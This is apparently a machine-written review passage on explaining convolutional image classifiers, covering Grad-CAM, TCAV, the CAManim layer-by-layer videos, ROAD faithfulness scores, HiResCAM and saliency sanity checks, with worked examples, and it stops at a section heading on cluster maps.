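# Showing how a convolutional image classifier extracts features, layer by layer, with people in the loop

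## How a convolutional classifier extracts features, and what a saliency map leaves out

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is an image model whose layers slide small filters over the previous layer's output. A CNN classifier takes in pixels and outputs a score for each class, such as cat, zebra, or fire engine. Training sets the numbers in the filters, but beyond the first layer, people can't tell what a filter detects just by looking at its numbers.

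Researchers therefore compute post-hoc explanations, which are derived from a trained model without changing it. For images, the usual form is the saliency map, a heat map over the input image that marks the regions that matter for an output. It shows where the evidence is, but not what the network found there or how earlier layers built it up. Fewer researchers try to show the whole sequence of features, often with people in the loop to name, define, correct or judge them.

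### One image through a small network

*CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020) presents an interactive teaching tool built around Tiny VGG, a network small enough to trace by eye. Tiny VGG sorts pictures into ten everyday classes, including pizza, koala and espresso, and classifies 70.8% of its validation pictures correctly. Suppose the input is a photograph of a coffee cup, 64 by 64 pixels, with red, green and blue values at each pixel.

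The first layer has ten filters, each with a 3-by-3 block of weights for every colour channel. At each position in the picture, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and a constant, and writes the sum into a grid called the filter's feature map. A simplified filter with one grey channel might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. On a patch that is bright (1) only in its right column, the sum is 3. On a plain patch it is 0, and on a patch bright only in its left column it is −3. The map therefore has high values wherever the picture changes from dark to bright from left to right, as it might along one side of the cup. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then replaces every negative value with zero.

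The second layer also has ten filters, but each has a 3-by-3 block of weights for each of the first layer's ten maps, so it can respond to combinations, such as a vertical edge that meets a horizontal one. Max pooling then divides each map into 2-by-2 squares and keeps only the largest value in each. This halves the map's width and height and discards the exact position of a feature within its square. Tiny VGG then repeats the sequence of two convolutions and one pooling. The maps shrink from 62 by 62 after the first convolution to 13 by 13 after the last pooling, because each later 3-by-3 convolution, which uses no padding, also removes one pixel from every edge.

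Ten 13-by-13 maps contain 1,690 numbers. For each class, the output layer computes a weighted sum of all of them, called the class's logit. The softmax function then turns the ten logits into probabilities that add up to one. If the network classifies the image correctly, "espresso" gets the largest probability.

Each value in a feature map depends on only a limited part of the input picture, its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width of that part for a network with a single path from input to output:

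$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of layer $l$'s window and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$, the number of positions its window moves at each step. For Tiny VGG the formula gives 3 pixels after the first convolution, 5 after the second, 6 after pooling, then 10, 14 and 16. Each value below the output layer therefore depends on at most a 16-by-16-pixel square of the cup picture, and only the output layer combines evidence from the whole picture.

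### VGG-16

The larger network that recurs in this literature is VGG-16, which Simonyan and Zisserman designed for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet competition (*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, 2014). It takes a 224-by-224-pixel image and has sixteen layers, thirteen convolutional and three fully connected. The convolutional layers form five blocks, each followed by 2-by-2 max pooling. All filters are 3 by 3, and padding keeps the maps the same size within a block.

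| Block | Convolutional layers | Feature maps per layer | Size of each map | Receptive field at the last convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 5 pixels |
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 14 pixels |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 40 pixels |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 92 pixels |
| 5 | 3 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 196 pixels |

The receptive fields given by the formula above are outer limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that influence on a value follows a bell curve across the receptive field, and that the effective field takes up only a fraction of the theoretical one.

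The classifier's layers produce a total of 4,224 feature maps for a single photograph. That is too many for anyone to realistically look through, so any picture of the whole process has to show only a selection or merge them.

### Edges early, objects late

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) dates the first attempts to visualise CNNs to 2013, starting with *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus worked on an eight-layer network that predates VGG-16. To see what had produced one value in a feature map, they set every other value in that layer to zero and ran the layers in reverse. They returned each value to the position where max pooling had found it, applied a ReLU, convolved with the flipped filters, and repeated this down to the pixels.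 They did this for each map's nine strongest responses across a large set of pictures.

These results became the field's standard account of what each layer detects. Layer 2 responded to corners and to edges combined with colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, and layer 4 to more class-specific features such as dog faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 responded to whole objects in varied poses, including keyboards and dogs. The nine source pictures for one layer-5 feature map had no obvious common subject, but the reconstructions showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background.

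In a second experiment, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a picture and recorded the activity of the strongest layer-5 map and the probability of the correct class. On a photograph of a car, the map responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but covering the wheel changed the class probability most. A feature can be strongly active and still have little effect on the network's answer, so any account of the features needs to measure their importance as well as picture them.

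*Striving for Simplicity* (2014) points out that the reconstructions use the pooling positions from one particular picture, so they depend on that picture and do not directly show what the filter has learned. The review *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) confirms the general progression from edges to objects, but criticizes such readings for usually relying on visual inspection by the people who invented the method.

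### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM supplies a measure of importance and is the saliency method on which several later systems build. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the logit $y^c$ of a class $c$ and the feature maps $A^1, A^2, \dots$ of one convolutional layer, normally the last. The gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ is the rate at which the logit would change if the value in row $i$, column $j$ of map $k$ rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over the $Z$ positions of the map, which yields a single weight per map:

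$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the maps with these weights and keeps the positive part:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Averaging the gradient over positions loses nothing in a simpler network that takes the mean of each final feature map and computes the logit as a weighted sum of those means, $y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{ij} A^k_{ij}$, because the gradient is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position of map $k$. Class activation mapping (CAM), the older method that Grad-CAM generalises, swaps the order of the two sums to split this logit exactly into one contribution per position. VGG-16 has fully connected layers between the last feature maps and the logit, so the gradient can differ from one position to the next, and replacing it with its average is then an approximation.

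A small case shows the arithmetic. Suppose the layer has two 2-by-2 feature maps, with these values and these gradients of the "cat" logit:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.2\\ 0.8 & 0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 3\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},\quad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^2} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.1 & -0.5\\ -0.3 & -0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

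The average gradients are $\alpha_1 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 = -0.25$. The weighted sum and its positive part are

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}2 & -0.75\\ 0.75 & -0.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad L = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 0.75 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Stretching this over the photograph gives a heat map with a bright top left corner, a dimmer patch below it and nothing on the right. The ReLU has removed the evidence against "cat". Selvaraju and colleagues justify the ReLU by reporting that without it, the error in locating the object in ImageNet pictures rose from 59.65% to 74.98%.

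For VGG-16, the sum covers 512 feature maps and produces a 14 by 14 grid. The formula works at any convolutional layer, but the resulting heatmaps locate the object less and less well at shallower layers, which Selvaraju and colleagues attribute to smaller receptive fields and purely local features. Running Grad-CAM at every depth is therefore easy, but the heatmaps from early layers will be hard to read.

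### The cat's nose

If the bright corner in the example falls on a cat's nose, the network may have recognised the nose, as the highlight suggests, but it might equally have used the texture of the fur or the presence of whiskers. *Interpretable Network Visualizations* (Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method that groups feature maps layer by layer, uses this case to show why a saliency map is not enough.

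The arithmetic explains why the heat map cannot settle the matter. Take another network whose two maps are

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad \alpha_1 = 0.25,\qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix},\quad \alpha_2 = 0.5$$

The weighted sum is again 2 and 0.75 down the left and zero on the right, so the two heat maps are identical. But one feature supplied all of the positive evidence in the first network, while two features, which might be whiskers and fur, contributed equally to the bright corner in the second. Grad-CAM sums over the features, and their separate contributions can't be recovered from the sum.

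Receptive fields also make the heat map harder to interpret. Each cell of VGG-16's last grid covers a 16-pixel square when stretched over the picture, but its value can depend on a region up to 196 pixels wide. A bright cell on the nose may therefore partly reflect the eyes or ears. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that their coarse heat map locates the cat but leaves unclear why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They multiply the map by a fine-grained gradient image to bring out details such as stripes and pointed ears. This narrows the possible explanations, but a person still has to judge which of the visible details mattered.

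Sometimes the location shown by a heat map is enough to lead people to a problem. Selvaraju and colleagues retrained VGG-16 on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses, but it reached only 82% accuracy on their test pictures. The heat maps highlighted faces and hair. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the total number the same, accuracy rose to 90%. The heat maps showed only the location, and people identified the gender stereotype by also examining the errors and the counts.

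### Testing for a concept by name

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which starts instead with a concept that a person names. A concept here is a visual property that people can recognise, such as a colour, a texture or an object. TCAV then measures whether the network's answer is sensitive to that concept. Its steps are as follows.

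1. An analyst collects pictures that show the concept, say striped textures. They need not come from the training data. For one class Kim and colleagues made do with 30 pictures per concept from a search engine.
2. The analyst collects random pictures as counterexamples.
3. The network processes both sets up to a chosen layer, and the analyst writes out each picture's activations there as one long vector. For the last convolution of VGG-16 this vector has 14 × 14 × 512 = 100,352 entries.
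4. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of vectors. The unit vector $v$ at right angles to its boundary, on the striped side, is the concept activation vector: the direction in which activations become more "striped".
5. For each picture $x$ of the class under study, say zebra, the analyst computes the sensitivity
$$S(x) = \nabla h_c\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v$$
where $f(x)$ is the activation vector and $h_c$ is the rest of the network, from that layer up to the logit of class $c$. $S(x)$ is the rate at which the logit changes as the activations move in the direction $v$.
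6. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures with a positive sensitivity:
$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_c : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_c|}$$

Suppose a layer has two values, the direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the gradient for one picture is $(2, -1)$. Then $S = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, so the picture counts as positive. If 90 of 100 zebra pictures count as positive, the score is 0.9.

Grad-CAM and the sensitivity $S(x)$ are local explanations because they concern a single picture. The TCAV score is a global explanation, which describes how the model treats a whole class. To draw a conclusion about a class from saliency maps, someone has to go through them one by one and generalise.

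Any set of pictures, even a random one, yields some direction $v$. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random counterexamples, and accept a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. The "dotted" concept scored high for zebras in one layer of a network called GoogLeNet but failed this test. Even when a concept passes, its score counts only the sign of $S(x)$, so a concept that raises every zebra logit slightly scores 1, the same as one that raises them a lot. The example pictures may also show things other than the concept they are labeled with. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by closeness to a "CEO" concept, pinstripes came first, presumably because CEOs often wear suits.

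The findings were mostly unsurprising. Red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras, but, more worryingly, "female" was highly relevant to aprons. The linear classifiers from step 4 also gave some quantitative support for the progression that Zeiler and Fergus had seen in their pictures. The classifiers identified colours accurately at every layer, while their accuracy for objects rose in the higher layers. Even when an early layer separates a concept well, the network may not use it, which is why the sensitivity in step 5 matters.

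Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often rated mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2), and TCAV showed that a kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2 was influencing its level-1 predictions. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight, but TCAV offers no way to do this. It also cannot find concepts that nobody thought to test, and Kim and colleagues list automatic concept discovery as future work.

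### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

An explanation can be good in several senses that are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how reasonable it seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. Usefulness is how much it improves someone's performance on a task, such as predicting the model's answers or finding its errors.

The complete list of VGG-16's 138 million weights is a faithful explanation of the network, but almost no reader could use it. A saliency map can have the opposite problem of being easy to read but unfaithful, which is harder to spot. Kim and colleagues cite work in which saliency maps from networks with randomised weights resembled those from the trained network. Such a map may highlight the cat and look plausible, yet it cannot show anything the network learned about cats.

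To test how faithful heat maps are, Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of 2,510 pictures, recorded how much the class score changed, and correlated those changes with the heat maps. Grad-CAM reached a rank correlation of 0.254, against 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for a pixel-level gradient method. They conclude that Grad-CAM is more faithful than the other two, and that ranking seems fair. But a correlation of 0.254 is weak, and the masking test is imperfect because, as Grün and colleagues found, the colour of the patch affects how important the hidden region appears.

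Kim and colleagues tested explanations against a known answer. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, and varied how often the caption was right. They then measured accuracy on pictures without captions to see whether each network had relied on the object or the text. TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty crowd workers looked at saliency maps and rated how much the image and the caption had mattered to the network. They correctly picked the more important of the two 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

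Neither of the two saliency methods in that study was Grad-CAM, and other tasks suit heat maps better. When Selvaraju and colleagues asked 43 workers which of two objects in a photograph a visualisation depicted, the workers answered correctly 61% of the time with the sharpened version of Grad-CAM and 44% with the plain gradient picture it builds on. Those workers had to identify where the evidence was. In the caption study, people had to judge what the network had relied on, although image and caption occupied different parts of the picture. A heat map over a cat's nose gives people less information for that judgement, because fur, whiskers and nose share the same few pixels.

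## CAManim: class activation maps at every layer, and tests of their faithfulness

Researchers usually compute Grad-CAM only at the last convolutional layer, which leaves out the earlier layers. *CAManim* (Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) computes a heat map at every layer and plays the heat maps in order as a video.

CAManim works with any class activation method, meaning any method that explains a layer by a weighted sum of its feature maps. The user picks a picture, a class and a method, and the software computes a heat map at each layer in turn, saving each one as a frame of a video. It counts every differentiable operation as a layer, so ResNet152, a network with 152 layers of weights, yields more than 400 frames. With one of the faster methods on an older graphics card, making a video took 17 seconds for a small network and 16 minutes for the slowest of the six networks that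 Kaczmarek and colleagues timed.

CAManim's main example is a photograph of a brown bear. Early frames highlight edges and small patterns across the picture, and later frames highlight mainly the bear. This fits the progression from edges to objects that Zeiler and Fergus described. But they showed one feature map at a time, while each CAManim frame adds up all the maps in a layer. Every frame therefore has the same limitation as the cat's nose example. At layer 50, for instance, the viewer can see where the evidence was but not which features supplied it.

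People do little in this method beyond watching. Kaczmarek and colleagues also retrained a network on 343 pictures to detect malignant tumours in breast ultrasound scans. They show the frames for one scan that the network classified correctly, and leave feedback from medical experts to future work.

### Local and global normalisation

To draw a heat map, the software has to convert its values to colours, normally by rescaling them to run from 0 to 1:

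$$\hat L^{\,l}_{ij} = \frac{L^{\,l}_{ij} - m}{M - m}$$

Here $L^{\,l}_{ij}$ is the value at row $i$, column $j$ of layer $l$'s heat map. The smallest and largest values, $m$ and $M$, are taken within that layer for local normalisation and across all layers for global normalisation.

Suppose the values run from 0 to 0.2 in layer 3 and from 0 to 5 in layer 40, and 5 is the highest value in any layer. With local normalisation, the brightest point in both frames is 1, and the viewer can see which places mattered most within each layer. With global normalisation, the brightest point of layer 3 falls to 0.04, and the viewer can see which layers had high values. For the first block of the DenseNet161 network, the local frame shows small patterns, and the global frame shows the same patterns much fainter.

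A layer's frame can look faint because its map is large, even if the layer matters as much as any other. In a network built only from convolutions, ReLUs, max pooling and fully connected layers, with no added constants, the products of activation and gradient add up to the class's logit at every layer. VGG-16's first block spreads that total over 50,176 positions and its last block over 196, so the average position in the first block gets 1/256 as much as in the last. Real networks do have added constants, and not every class activation method uses this product, but early layers will still tend to look faint because of their size. The local frames are therefore easier to interpret, as long as the viewer does not compare brightness between them.

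### Testing a heat map by removing pixels

Kaczmarek and colleagues also score every frame for faithfulness, with a score from a family of tests that alter the picture and measure how the network's output changes. A deletion test removes the pixels that the heat map ranks highest and records how far the class score or the accuracy falls. If the heat map is faithful, it should fall steeply, and removing the lowest-ranked pixels instead should change little. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred picture and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so with a faithful map the class score or accuracy should rise steeply.

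To remove a pixel from a picture, a test must replace it with another value, because the network needs an input at every position. Many earlier tests used one fixed value, such as the average colour. The network wasn't trained on pictures with such flat patches, so its score may fall because the picture looks strange rather than because the evidence is gone. Remove and Retrain (ROAR) addresses this by training a new classifier on the altered pictures, which takes a lot of computing.

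*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that retraining makes the second problem worse. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good heat map marks the object, so the test cuts a hole on the object's side. The retrained classifier can use the hole's position to get the answer, so its accuracy stays high and the good heat map gets a bad score. To see how much this matters on real pictures, Rong and colleagues trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes using only the shapes of the holes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures.

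Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), fills the holes so that they are hard to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. For example, if the direct neighbours sum to 1.8 and the diagonal ones also sum to 1.8, the new value is 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their values depend on each other, so the software solves for them all together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages. Rong and colleagues call this noisy linear imputation.

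CAManim applies it to a single frame as follows.

1. Rank the picture's pixels by the heat map.
2. Replace the most relevant 20% with imputed values, run the network, and record the change in the class score, $C_{\text{most}}$.
3. Go back to the original picture, replace the least relevant 20%, and record the change $C_{\text{least}}$.
4. Subtract the first change from the second and halve the result.
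5. Repeat with 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels and add up the four results:

$$\mathrm{ROAD} = \sum_{p}\frac{C^{\,p}_{\text{least}} - C^{\,p}_{\text{most}}}{2}$$

Suppose the network gives "bear" a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.50 without the most relevant 20% and to 0.88 without the least relevant 20%. The changes are −0.40 and −0.02, and the first term is 0.19. If the class score is a probability, each of the four terms can be at most 0.5, so their sum could reach 2. But the highest score Kaczmarek and colleagues list is 0.499, so their software may average the terms. If so, the maximum is 0.5, and some of their scores are close to perfect.

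ROAD gives more consistent rankings of explanation methods. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. With fixed values, the two rankings correlated at about zero, so the winning method depended on the removal order. With imputation, they correlated at 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Imputation also made retraining almost unnecessary, since the rankings with and without retraining correlated at 0.84 for one removal order and 0.94 for the other. One evaluation took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

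The eight methods were all variants of two methods that score individual pixels, and none was a class activation map. Rong and colleagues measured accuracy over whole datasets, whereas CAManim applies the test to one picture at a time. A correlation of 0.6 also leaves a good deal of disagreement. ROAD is clearly better than a test with grey holes, but its score for a single heat map of a bear is a rough measurement.

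### One score per layer

Kaczmarek and colleagues call the ROAD scores of all the frames, in order, the "yellow brick ROAD", or ybROAD. For ResNet152 and the bear, in 11 trials, the series has a mean of 0.204 and a maximum of 0.473 at layer 402. It starts at about 0.4, drops in the middle layers, and climbs again towards the end.

The high start is odd, because the first layers detect only edges and colours. Kaczmarek and colleagues explain that the early heat maps mark many small regions throughout the picture, and that disturbing all of them makes the picture hard to classify. The late maximum, on their account, comes when the heat map covers the whole bear. (They write of the network "learning" larger features along the way, but its weights do not change. The series follows depth, not training.)

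The way ROAD fills holes probably also contributes to the high start. Where brightness is even or changes steadily, averaging the neighbours nearly restores the original value, so removing those pixels has little effect. Along an edge, averaging blurs the picture. A heat map that ranks edges highest and plain surfaces lowest will therefore tend to score well, regardless of what the network did with the edges. An edge detector, which does not use the network, might score well for the same reason. If so, a score of 0.4 at an early layer does not show the same degree of faithfulness as 0.4 at a late one.

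### Does the best layer beat the last one?

Kaczmarek and colleagues present the series as a way to choose a layer. The usual choice is a somewhat arbitrary layer near the end, but they propose using the layer with the highest ROAD score. They compare the two choices in 12 conditions, which combine two networks, two pictures (the bear, and a photograph of a cat and a dog) and several class activation methods. ScoreCAM, one of these methods, uses no gradients. It masks the picture with each feature map and weights the map by the resulting change in the class score. EigenCAM uses the main pattern of variation across the feature maps and ignores the class.

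| Network | Class | Method | Mean of layers | Final layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | dog | ScoreCAM | 0.133 | about 0 | 0.499 |
| ResNet152 | bear | ScoreCAM | 0.107 | about 0 | 0.491 |
| ResNet152 | bear | EigenCAM | 0.153 | about 0 | 0.486 |
| ResNet152 | cat | ScoreCAM | 0.029 | about 0 | 0.301 |
| ResNet152 | dog | GradCAMElementWise | 0.120 | about 0 | 0.228 |
| ResNet152 | cat | HiResCAM | 0.030 | about 0 | 0.222 |
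| ResNet152 | cat | LayerCAM | 0.049 | about 0 | 0.184 |
| DenseNet169 | dog | EigenCAM | 0.043 | 0.124 | 0.334 |
| DenseNet169 | dog | LayerCAM | 0.110 | 0.111 | 0.309 |
| DenseNet169 | dog | GradCAMElementWise | 0.106 | 0.107 | 0.267 |
| DenseNet169 | bear | EigenCAM | 0.167 | 0.429 | 0.470 |
| DenseNet169 | bear | HiResCAM | 0.128 | 0.452 | 0.463 |

The best layer scores higher than the final layer in all 12 rows, but it could not have scored lower, because the final layer is one of the layers compared. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates the gain. If 400 layers were equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, the highest score would still be about three standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers have related scores, which shrinks this effect, but Kaczmarek and colleagues do call the series noisy.

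The largest gains have a further problem. All seven ResNet152 rows have a final score within about 0.0001 of zero, whatever the picture, class or method. Heat maps that were just poor would be unlikely to have such similar scores. ResNet152 ends with an average-pooling layer, which reduces each feature map to one number, and a fully connected layer. Neither has a spatial map. A heat map with the same value everywhere ranks no pixel above another, so both removals alter the same pixels and the ROAD score is zero. Kaczmarek and colleagues warn that frames from such layers are "uninformative" and say users should filter them out, but they do not name the layer they count as final. If it is one of these, the seven rows compare the best heat map with a uniform one.

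That leaves five rows for DenseNet169. The gain is 0.16 to 0.21 for the dog, but only 0.04 and 0.01 for the bear. A fair test would choose the layer on one set of pictures and score it on another. It would also include RandomCAM, a control made of random numbers, which Kaczmarek and colleagues ran for their videos but left out of this table.

A map can get a high ROAD score without being specific to the class. EigenCAM doesn't use the class, but it scores 0.486 for the bear, presumably because the bear is the only large object. For the cat in the picture with two animals, it highlighted the dog, and its ROAD score was negative. Kaczmarek and colleagues also caution that letting users pick the layer that seems to explain the prediction best invites confirmation bias. For example, a doctor might choose the frame that agrees with the diagnosis.

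### Averaged gradients in shallow layers

Even when the layer is well chosen, how much its heat map reveals depends on the method that draws it. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients. Draelos and Carin (2020) point out in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that this can highlight places the network did not use. Multiplying by a single weight either preserves the feature map's pattern or reverses all its signs, even when the gradients show that the feature counted for the class in one place and against it in another.

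This matters most in shallow layers, where a filter for vertical edges responds to both a cat's whiskers and the fence behind the cat. An edge on the whiskers may raise the "cat" logit while an edge on the fence lowers it, and a single weight for the filter can't represent both effects. In the last layers, a filter that responds to cat faces is more likely to have the same effect wherever it responds.

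HiResCAM, the method that Draelos and Carin propose, skips the averaging. It multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position and then adds up the maps:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

In *LayerCAM*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also use a separate weight for each position, but they set negative gradients to zero before multiplying. They designed the method to produce usable heat maps at different depths, which they merge so that late layers supply the rough location and early layers the fine detail.

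Take an edge map with just two positions:

| | Whiskers | Fence |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient of "cat" | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Grad-CAM (average gradient 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| HiResCAM | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| LayerCAM | 1.8 | 0 |

Grad-CAM marks the fence as strongly as the whiskers, although the fence counted against "cat". If the fence's gradient had been −0.9, the average would have been zero and Grad-CAM would have marked neither. HiResCAM and LayerCAM both pick out the whiskers, but they differ when feature maps make opposite contributions at the same position. If one map contributes 1 and another −1, HiResCAM shows 0 and LayerCAM shows 1, so LayerCAM can mark a position where the evidence cancels out.

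Selvaraju and colleagues attributed the poor heat maps of shallow layers to the layers themselves, but the weights given to the feature maps are probably part of the cause. *Relevance-CAM* (2021) weights the feature maps differently and reports class-specific heat maps even in shallow layers.

These heat maps are easy to misread because each CAManim frame combines what one layer detected with how the rest of the network used it. For example, an early frame may outline the bear and leave out the trees. The early layer has responded to edges everywhere, and its filters cover too few pixels at a time to recognise a bear. The outline appears because the gradient, which depends on all the later layers, highlights the edges that those layers used for "bear".

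### What HiResCAM guarantees

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows exactly which locations raised the class score, under two conditions. The network must end in a single fully connected layer, and the heat map must come from the last convolutional layer. The logit is then a weighted sum of the last activations plus a constant:

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient at each position is the weight $w^{c,k}_{ij}$, so the HiResCAM values add up to the logit minus the constant. At an earlier layer, more ReLUs and convolutions lie between the activations and the logit, so the gradient describes only the effect of small changes and the proof no longer holds. VGG-16 does not meet the first condition because it has three fully connected layers. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with such a guarantee for every network and every layer.

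At most one frame in a CAManim video therefore has the guarantee. In standard ResNets and DenseNets, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce the same map for that frame, because these networks average each final feature map and Grad-CAM's averaging then loses nothing. The two methods differ in earlier frames, but neither is proven faithful there.

Draelos and Carin removed the pooling from a ResNet and a DenseNet to compare the methods on networks where they differ and the proof holds. On 1,449 photographs, Grad-CAM's heat maps deviated from the true contributions for all 20 classes. They then showed crowd workers 250 pairs of heat maps without saying which method had made which. Grad-CAM's maps looked more plausible even though they were less faithful. For 18 of the 20 classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be the one focused on the object, and its maps also overlapped better with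 hand-drawn outlines of the objects.

Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with the object must not be used to test faithfulness. If a network recognises trains by their tracks, a faithful heat map should mark the tracks. The same objection applies to LayerCAM, which Jiang and colleagues evaluated by how well it locates and outlines objects. Their results show that it is good at finding objects, but not whether it shows what the network used.

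Newer variants have not settled how to choose the weights. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) still describes Grad-CAM as a standard baseline, and finds that several of its successors remain sensitive to noisy gradients or lose fine detail by smoothing the gradients.

### Heat maps from randomised networks

Even if looking at heat maps is a poor way to judge them, a simple check can rule out the worst methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a network's heat maps changed when they destroyed what it had learned. They replaced the weights of the top layer with random numbers, then those of the next layer down, and so on to the bottom, and compared the heat map at each stage with the original. In a second check, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, trained a network to memorise the wrong labels, and compared its heat maps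 with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies it with Grad-CAM. Both methods' pictures barely changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and guided backpropagation looked much like the output of an edge detector. In experiments by Selvaraju and colleagues, crowd workers had identified objects best with Guided Grad-CAM, the sharpened version. It helped people see the object, but much of the detail came from the photograph rather than from what the network had learned.

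Whether a method passes the random-weights test can depend on how its maps are compared. With gradient times input, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network were given random weights. The maps were similar to the originals when plus and minus signs were ignored, but almost uncorrelated with them when the signs were included. On a measure of structural similarity, even Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the methods that failed.

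Later work disputed what the checks measure. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods which leave gradients unmodified respond to random weights, but noted that results depend on how one randomises the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) made the more basic objection that the outcome depends on the pictures. When a photograph contains one prominent object, heat maps from a trained and an untrained network may both cover it. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, guided backpropagation passed as well as plain gradients did.

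A method that fails the randomisation check on suitable pictures is useless for studying what a network learned, but a pass shows only that the heat map depends on the weights. Grad-CAM passed, and it can still mark the fence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the check to a newer type of image model and found little similarity between heat maps before and after randomisation. It concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, which this result does not establish.

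Grad-CAM passed Adebayo and colleagues' test at the last convolutional layer, so that result also can't be assumed to hold for CAManim's early frames. Draelos and Carin note that HiResCAM, applied to the input picture itself, would be identical to gradient times input, the method that left the bird visible. HiResCAM frames from the first few layers are close to that case, so a bear might show up in them even if the weights were random. Running CAManim on a randomised network would settle this and take no longer than making the original video.

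## Interpretable Network Visualizations: grouping feature maps layer by layer

A CAManim frame adds up a layer's feature maps, which hides the individual features, but most layers have too many maps to show one by one. Bianchi and colleagues' method instead sorts each layer's feature maps into a few groups and merges each group into one heat map, called a cluster map. It also gives each cluster map a percentage for its importance to the predicted class. The resulting Interpretable Network Visualization (INV) has one column of cluster maps per layer. People name what each cluster map highlights by playing an online guessing game.

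Grouping is reasonable because many maps in a layer are nearly the same. *FD-CAM* (2022), which presents a class activation method, shows sets of very similar maps in one layer responding to the same parts of an image. It switches similar maps on and off together to measure their effect. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) also groups a layer's maps by similarity. It averages each group, masks the image with the average and records the class score. Both methods use the groups to produce a single heat map, whereas INV shows the groups to the viewer separately.

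### From feature maps to cluster maps

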